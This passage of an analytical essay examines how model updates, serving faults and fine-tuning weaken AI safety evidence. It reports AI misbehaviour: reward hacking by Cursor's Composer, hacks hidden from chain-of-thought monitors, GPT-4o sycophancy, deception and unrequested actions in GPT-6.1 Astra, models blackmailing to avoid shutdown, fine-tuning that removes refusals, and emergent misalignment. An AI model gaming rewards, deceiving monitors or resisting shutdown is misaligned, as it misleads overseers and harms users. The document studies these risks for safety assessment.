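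KL divergence is still a useful guide to where problems may lie. Across 256 trained variants, Usama and Qadir found that it closely tracked the share of unrelated decisions that changed. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that when the strength of six fine-tuned changes to one model was varied, failure rates roughly followed a common curve against KL divergence, over about four powers of ten. A developer could use such a curve to decide which versions to test hardest, but not to guarantee that a particular version is safe.

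Any guarantee also applies only to the kind of input on which the developer measured the drift. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in a model's rate of unsafe answers. But the researchers measured KL divergence in the prompt format used for training, so they could not extend the bound to plain chat.

Even a very small average drift gives no protection against an attacker. With δ = 0.001, the new model could behave completely differently on one input in a thousand and exactly like the old one on the rest. An ordinary user would rarely see the difference, but an attacker who found one of those inputs could send it every time. Ladkin and Littlewood make the same point about their maintenance mode, which a malicious insider who knew the combination could use to keep the software out of action almost continually.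 To cover attacks, the developer would have to limit the drift on every input an attacker might choose.

### The cost of testing every version

If neither past results nor drift bounds are enough, the developer has to test the new model. The obvious approach is regression testing: running the same kinds of test on the old and new models to see whether anything got worse. This takes a great many tests when failures are rare.

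Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two rates, the usual formula for the number of tests per version is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

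which comes to roughly 23,500. The developer would expect about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one, and with fewer tests the gap would be too easy to confuse with chance. If the old results are on file, each update needs only one new set of tests, but twelve updates still need about 282,000.

Grading the answers often takes more work than running the tests. Usama and Qadir describe DISCERN, a method in which people grade answers only where the original and changed models disagree. This saves work on multiple-choice questions, where most answers stay the same. It would save much less in open-ended chat, where even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

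The developer could also skip the comparison and repeat the zero-failure test, which takes only 3,000 trials. But a model will pass reliably only if its failure rate is far below the limit. A model that fails 0.05% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. The developer would often reject a good update or have to run a larger test that allows some failures.

Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If a developer submits twelve such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 46%.

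*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes a method for AI systems that carry out statistical analyses, which keeps the chance of ever approving an invalid version below a fixed limit, however many versions the developer submits. It works when the developer can simulate data with no real effect to find and run the system on enough of it to count the false discoveries. Developers cannot similarly simulate everything people might ask of a general-purpose assistant.

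### Giving old evidence partial credit

Throwing away every old result after a small change also seems wrong. Other industries have long faced this problem, and their rules vary in strictness. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts a record of successful operation as "proven in use" evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. French railway law instead requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one in safety.

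Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think one could reasonably call the IEC rule "too Draconian". Small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so the old record should still count as some evidence that the changed system is reliable, and an assessor has to decide how much weight to give it.

They propose starting from the reasons to believe the new system is no worse. A manufacturer may have fixed a known fault, or used a development process with a better record. Their strongest example is an added safety monitor that can only step in to prevent harm. The new system should then fail only where the old one failed, although the monitor could introduce a fault of its own. A language-model developer could make the same argument for a filter that only blocks answers. Retraining offers no such guarantee, since the medical update turned right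 answers on other subjects into wrong ones.

Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and other reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to turn such beliefs into numbers. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor must say how likely every possible failure rate is before seeing the test results, but few assessors can justify that much detail. In the conservative version, they state only the few beliefs they can defend, then use whichever complete set of beliefs consistent with those gives the worst result.

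Littlewood and colleagues work through a case in which an assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The doubts of 1% and 10% add up to at most 11%, by the union bound again. Before any tests, the worst case is that the new system fails every time with probability 0.11, and otherwise fails exactly 0.1% of the time. Its expected failure rate is

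0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001 = 0.111, or about 11%

Clean tests of the new system quickly rule out the most extreme possibilities, such as that it fails every time. After ten clean tests, the most damaging possibility left is a failure rate of about 9.6%, which is high enough to raise the expected failure rate but low enough that the system would pass all ten tests more than a third of the time. The assessor recalculates with the 11% of doubt assigned to that rate. For comparison, the last column below shows the expected rate for someone who ignores the old system and starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely.

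| Clean tests of the new system | Worst case, using the old evidence | Ignoring the old system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The old evidence matters a great deal when the developer has run only ten new tests, but hardly at all after a thousand. The last column depends on a starting belief chosen for convenience, so it is not a worst case, but it shows how a long run of clean tests can replace the old record as the main evidence. The figures are expected rates, so 0.104% is a weaker result than 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

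In the worst case, the expected failure rate never falls below 0.1%, no matter how many tests the new system passes. The assessor has said only that the old system's rate is probably no worse than 0.1% and that the new system is probably no worse than the old, so both rates could be exactly 0.1%. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to say more about how good the old system might be. If the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, the worst-case expected rate falls to 0.036% after 1,000 clean tests and keeps falling with more. That belief may be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown program, but it is hard to justify for a frontier language model.

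Littlewood and colleagues also warn assessors against starting with their beliefs about the old system and updating them with the new tests, even if they are certain that the new system is no worse. This gives too favourable a result. In one of their examples, the worst-case rate after 10,000 clean tests is about 0.014%, but this method gives 0.008%. An assessor who uses it is counting the new tests as evidence that the system is exceptionally good, with no grounds to think it any better than its predecessor.

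More evidence about the old system can weaken the conclusion about the new one. Salako and colleagues calculate how far an autonomous car must drive in a new city before an assessor can be 95% confident of its safety. A longer safe record in the old city reduces this distance at first, but beyond a certain point it increases it. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a car that is very safe in the old city but just short of acceptable in the new one, and a longer perfect record gives that possibility more weight. They expect readers to find this absurd, and advise assessors who get such a result to look for relevant knowledge they forgot to state, rather than choose whichever assumptions give the best answer.

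Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, illustrate how much new evidence old evidence can replace. They consider an autonomous car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 trouble-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, and they leave software updates for future work.

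Another option is to claim less at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that a regulator who certifies a new aircraft needs to be confident only about the first six months of service, when few aircraft will be flying, rather than its whole working life. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. This works only if the software stays the same long enough for the experience to build up. A developer who replaces a model every month would begin each new period with a record from an earlier model.

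## Updates by the developer

A developer can change a frontier model several times in a year without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, received five major updates in the year after its launch, each involving new post-training.

### How a served model changes

A developer can change what customers receive in several ways, some of them unintended.

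| Change | What differs | New weights? |
|---|---|---|
| New post-training run | The examples or tasks the model has learned from | Yes |
| Changed reward | The scores that decide which answers training makes more likely | Yes |
| New system prompt or safety filter | The standing instructions, or the program that blocks some requests and answers | No |
| Compression | The precision of the stored weights | Yes, but without retraining |
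| Serving fault | The route a request takes, or the software and hardware that turn weights into text | No |
| Redirected name | The checkpoint that a model name leads to | Yes, for anyone who uses that name |

Customers may not notice any of these updates. If a general model name always points to the version the developer currently recommends, a customer's program can start using a new checkpoint without any change to its code.

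Developers also release models under new names in quick succession. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and was preparing another version for October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 in a post of the same name (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Seven weeks later, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) listed a new Gemini 4 range named Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on April 16. All of these intervals are shorter than the six-month hospital trial in the AMLAS guidance.

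### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of the five GPT-4o updates made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In the company's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

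Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' concerns against the good test results and released the update.

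The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted less than a week, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

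OpenAI's written standard for its models, the Model Spec, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. In the 2019 lifecycle survey's terms, the verification was not comprehensive, because nobody had written a test for the requirement against sycophancy. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test and the new reward signal both measured users' approval, so the test was poorly suited to show that approval was the wrong thing to reward.

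OpenAI responded by making behaviour such as deception and sycophancy grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only testers' judgement. It also admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle.

### Faults with no new model

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse for some users although Anthropic had not retrained anything. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that serve the model, which runs on three kinds of hardware. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted out-of-place characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. The third came from a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, and could make the system drop the most probable next token.

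The first bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4. At first it affected few requests, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it reached 16% in the worst hour. A status notice quoted by Willison (2025) dates another fault, in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, to August 26 through September 5. Anthropic was still identifying affected models on September 12, when it added the older Opus 3 to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

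Users found the problem first, and their complaints initially looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's evaluations had missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company has since added tests for out-of-place characters in the output.

The 3,000-test rule requires a constant probability of a bad answer, but that probability varied with the hour and with the server that handled the request. A safety case that named the checkpoint as its only validity condition would still have appeared sound throughout.

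*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar experience at Anthropic in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. On March 26 it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every turn, so the model kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. A third change, a line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers, turned out to lower the score on one evaluation by 3%.

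The reasoning bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments had made it harder to reproduce inside the company, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on April 10. It now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build. Customers who used the same models directly through its API were unaffected, so for those weeks "Opus 4.6" behaved differently in different products.

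### Training that spoils the evidence

An update can also make a model harder to check. Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs that a model is about to cheat. One common form is reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by making a faulty program pass its tests without fixing it.

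Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
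| Share of hacks the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention its hacks less often in the other run. If the features of the solutions reliably indicate the number of hacks, hacks that the model did not mention became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

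Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. Safety cases often rely on a monitor's detection rate, which here would have fallen sharply even though the monitor had not changed. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so no customer received the altered weights.

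Anthropic made a similar mistake in models it did release. According to the essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. The essay estimates that a few hours' work would have revealed the larger problem, because inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have turned up several bad ones.

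It is unclear how much harm this did. One commenter objected that the affected tasks were mostly office work and computer use, where the reward should depend only on whether the model finished the job. Another replied that a grading model that can see the reasoning may well mark down a stated plan to cheat, even if its instructions mention only the result. The essay notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the reasoning. A developer whose argument relied on it would need to show, for each new checkpoint, that the reasoning had not affected any reward during training.

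### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has cut the time between updates to a few hours. Its Composer model writes and edits code at a programmer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on live use:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
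2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes to users and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours. It is this short because this kind of training works best on data from the checkpoint it is adjusting. Older data makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

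A/B tests of Composer 1.5 showed modest gains. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to hack its reward while serving users. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures would not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

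The other hack was harder to recognise. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The reward for an earlier Cursor model helps to explain the attraction. That model, Tab, suggests the programmer's next change, and Cursor updated it every two hours or less. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

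0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does better to show nothing whenever *p* is below 25%. For Tab this was the intention, because poor suggestions distract people. In Composer, a clarifying question played the same part as silence, and nothing in the reward ever made it a bad choice. The share of responses containing edits would have gone on falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

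Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has an advantage over simulation when a model cheats. In a simulation, cheating just raises the model's score, whereas real users complain, and each complaint works as a bug report. This argument is persuasive for faults that users notice and dislike, but users can also reward faults that they like or don't notice. GPT-4o's users noticed its flattery, and many of them rewarded it. A programmer who accepts code with a hidden security flaw also rewards the flaw.

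Such frequent updates also weaken the statistical guarantee. A five-hour cycle produces about 34 checkpoints a week. If each has a 1% chance of being worse than the last, then by the earlier calculation the guaranteed confidence in a 0.1% failure rate drops from 0.95 to about 0.61 in the first week. Cursor could run thousands of automatically graded tests in every cycle, but no outside evaluator could study each checkpoint before the next one replaced it.

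A safety case could still include the claim that every checkpoint had passed stated tests before release. It could also rely on limits outside the model, such as a sealed environment that restricts Composer to the project it is working on. It could include a limit on how long a fault would last, provided that monitoring would detect the fault and Cursor could quickly restore an older checkpoint. Cursor could not rely on the next update to fix the fault, because each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights and can inherit its faulty behavior. The safety case could not support a claim about rare failures that neither the tests nor the users would reveal.

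### A release that OpenAI stopped

Tests before release can work when the developer has time to run them and is prepared to act on the results. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been preparing for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model would also go beyond what people had asked of it without asking for further directions.

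Gangwar writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up something of commercial value. The decision also suggests that the company had learned from GPT-4o. In its 2025 account, OpenAI said it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress rather than to block releases, but sixteen months later it blocked a release because of poor results on deception. OpenAI lost little time, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

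This is good evidence that the gate can reject a bad model, but a single rejection is little evidence of how many bad models get through. GPT-6.1 Astra was a major release with an obvious problem. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than its predecessors. A routine update with a less obvious version of the same fault might pass. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection also matters for a safety case, because the same company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and another company might have released the model.

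### Whether safety training survives later training

A developer who updates a model hopes that its good behaviour from earlier training will carry over. If it reliably did, safety evidence from before the update would deserve more weight.

Earlier research had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this by training Claude on similar scenarios. The training improved Claude's score on the blackmail test but not its results in separate audits, so the model had apparently learned little beyond the test.

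Training models less directly worked better. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Combined with stories about AIs behaving well, these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

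To test whether such gains would last, the team trained several versions of a small Claude model on different starting data, then gave each further reinforcement learning. The improvements persisted. That is encouraging, but the further training also aimed at harmlessness, so it was unlikely to undo them. Training for speed, coding skill or users' approval would be a harder test, since the GPT-4o update shows that a new reward can weaken a restraint that an older one maintained.

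Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good example answers. The finished versions had also been through reinforcement learning. The two sets of models scored much alike on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and reward hacking, so the later training seems to have left these models' average level of safety roughly unchanged.

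The researchers warn that this may not be true of other companies' models or of later Geminis. Similar averages can also hide many individual changes, as they did in the medical fine-tuning experiment.

Good behaviour that survives another round of training may still be limited to the kinds of situations in which the developer taught it, as it was when Anthropic trained Claude on scenarios like those in the test. By contrast, fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes causes misconduct across many subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

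Repeating the old safety tests after an update shows whether the model still behaves as it did in the situations those tests cover. If the update gives people new uses for the model, the developer needs to test those uses too, even if every old score is unchanged.

### Knowing which model is in use

All of this depends on people knowing when the model has changed. A developer can help by offering pinned versions. Each pinned version has its own name, often ending in a date, and that name always refers to the same checkpoint. Customers can test that checkpoint and keep using it after the general name has moved to a newer one.

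Pinning a model fixes its weights but not the software that runs them. In 2025, faults at Anthropic degraded some Claude models without a new release, so a customer who had pinned one of them could still have received worse answers.

Pinning is also temporary, because developers withdraw old models. A commenter on *Is Gemini 3 scheming in the wild* tried to replicate a finding about the behaviour of Gemini 3 Pro, but Google had already deprecated that model, so the commenter had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro. A safety case for a pinned version is useful to a customer only until that version is retired, so the customer needs to finish testing a replacement before then.

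Customers can also test whether the model behind an interface is still the one they assessed. The simplest way is to send the same prompts regularly and compare how often each answer appears. Comparing the answers word for word would cause constant false alarms, since even a frozen model varies its answers.

Suppose the assessed model refuses a certain borderline request 90% of the time. By the sample-size formula used earlier for regression testing, about 200 answers from each period give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%:

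*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196

This is far fewer than the 23,500 tests needed to detect a doubling of rare failures, because the customer can choose prompts to which the old model gives varying answers, and new training is likely to change how often each answer appears. The result shows that the old evidence may no longer apply, but not whether the new model is more dangerous.

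The test has other weaknesses. A serving fault that affects 1% of requests will affect only about two of 200 prompts, which is too few to notice. A customer who runs the test daily, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should also expect about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would reduce these but require more prompts.

The developer's own safety results may come from a slightly different model than the one on sale. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that all evaluations were run on a "near-final release checkpoint". This is understandable, since testing takes time and training may continue meanwhile, but a safety case for the released model then has to explain what changed after that checkpoint and why the results still apply. Even a short gap may include a significant change. The smaller of Anthropic's two training errors in Opus 4.6 fell mostly in the last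 part of training, which the essay about the error considers especially influential.

A model's documentation can also change. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* allows for revisions as the company improves the model, so two people who cite the same card may be relying on descriptions of different versions. A safety case should record the card's date and the exact model version.

These problems all affect the customer's own safety case. A clinic might use a frontier model to sort patients' messages by urgency. It has written a system prompt, collected 3,000 old messages with the correct priority for each, and found that the model handles them safely. When the developer replaces the model, the clinic needs new results on those messages and may need a new prompt. Anthropic notes that each of its models behaves slightly differently, and that its staff spend time before every release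 adapting Claude Code to the new one. The clinic has to do the same work with far less information than the developer has.

The clinic cannot inspect the training data or the rewards, and the release notes may not help. OpenAI conceded that its notes on GPT-4o updates had given too little detail about what had changed. Without knowing what changed, the clinic cannot assume that any of its old test results still hold, so it has to repeat every test. It can do this before switching if the developer gives notice and keeps both versions available for long enough. If the developer switches a general model name to a new version overnight, the clinic will be sorting real patients' messages with a model it has not tested until somebody notices.

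## Fine-tuning by customers and by holders of open weights

The clinic could also change the model itself. If the model keeps underrating messages about chest pain, the clinic can fine-tune it on old messages that nurses sorted correctly. The developer didn't choose this data, and its safety case doesn't cover the new weights.

### Two routes to a modified model

A customer of a paid fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the provider trains the model on them. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, ten examples are enough to start a job, and 50 to 100 can improve the results. The provider keeps the new weights and runs the new model for the customer.

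The other route is to download weights that a developer has published and train them further. The developer doesn't see the data, may never learn that the new model exists and can't take back the copies.

| | Paid service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the training data | The customer and the company | Whoever does the training |
| Who can test the new model | The customer and the company | Whoever holds it |
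| Who can put filters around it | The customer and the company | Whoever runs it |
| Who can withdraw it | The customer or the company | Each holder, for their own copy only |

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning, and under its published schedule even existing customers cannot start new training after January 6, 2027. Google still offers self-service fine-tuning, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples. Some companies give customers more control. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which customers supply the training code and rewards as well as the data.

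*What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters began with light fine-tuning of commercial models, which improved at the intended tasks but got worse at others. The company now continues the pretraining of an open-weight model on its own data, then applies several rounds of post-training.

### Weaker refusals after a little training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat from its published weights, and gave each model 330 harmful requests of kinds that the developers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share graded 5, the most harmful.

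| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary tasks and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the experiments used different system prompts. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20.

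The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter most to an honest customer, who would have no reason to suspect such data. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. On Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, so a safety case for a fine-tuned model has to record the training settings as well as the data.

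The clinic probably wouldn't notice such a change, because its test messages come from patients describing symptoms, and few if any ask for something the model should refuse. The fine-tuned model could sort every message correctly and still comply with most of the requests it used to refuse.

Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped, but did not restore the original behaviour. Mixing 100 refusals into the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, adding 500 refusals cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

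These models are now very old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI report that they cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving its abilities. They did this shortly before the company published the model's weights.

### Misconduct far from the training data

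Emergent misalignment can affect people who ask for nothing harmful, whereas a loss of refusals matters only when someone makes a harmful request. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including talk of killing people and taking over the world. The same kind of training on secure code did not have this effect.

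The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that insecure code was only one of many triggers of broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set caused broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than absurd ones, and they are also harder to find in a data set.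 Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

To explain this, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's behavior changed. Ten features had especially strong control over the misconduct, and the team named the strongest "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, training on bad answers strengthens a kind of character that the model could already imitate.

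In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised the misalignment rate to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If the models learned these characters in pretraining, a checkpoint that passes every safety test already contains them, and a customer's data can bring them out.

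It is less clear how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, each with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds. They were among the largest models tested, which is a bad sign for frontier models. Three others became misaligned with only one seed. A customer who repeats a fine-tuning job that went well can't assume the second model is as safe as the first.

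Real data may also be less risky than the artificial sets. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from natural, human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When the data mixed right and wrong answers, the result depended on the share that were wrong. A clinic with a few mislabelled messages therefore faces much less risk than these experiments might suggest, though nobody has established what share of wrong answers is safe for every model.

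A single overall rate of misconduct can also hide important differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in very different ways. A developer who screens customers' models with a single misalignment score could therefore easily miss the kind of misconduct that matters. The researchers trained each combination of model and data set only once, so the detailed results for any one fine-tuned model are uncertain.

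Most of the detailed evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier. Outside researchers can test only models they can fine-tune. OpenAI's guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning, so researchers cannot use that service to check whether GPT-6 Astra has the same weakness.

### Preventing and reversing the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest stopping the training early. They saved a checkpoint every five steps and found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. At the last checkpoint with no statistically significant misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average. The method takes few extra resources, but the customer has to test for misalignment at each checkpoint, and a test can miss rare failures. Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 answers from each model. By the 3/*n* rule, even 720 faultless answers would only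 support an upper limit of about 0.4% on the failure rate.

A customer of OpenAI's service couldn't stop fine-tuning before the misalignment appeared, because OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each full pass through the data, and in these experiments the misalignment appeared during the first pass. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

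Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused in a model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reasons for caution about this remedy. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to correct the models almost at once, but much of that effect came from differences in the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly.

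A repair may also hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises a study of three methods that developers use in production. All three reduced the misconduct, but it could still appear in certain contexts, some of them harmless. A customer who has repaired a model should therefore test it with ordinary questions and also with prompts that resemble the bad training data, which is possible only if somebody has kept that data.

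### What fine-tuning services check

The companies that run these services can screen the training data, test the new model before serving it and keep filters outside the model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the first two safeguards for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Software scans the data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if the answers are harmful too often. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

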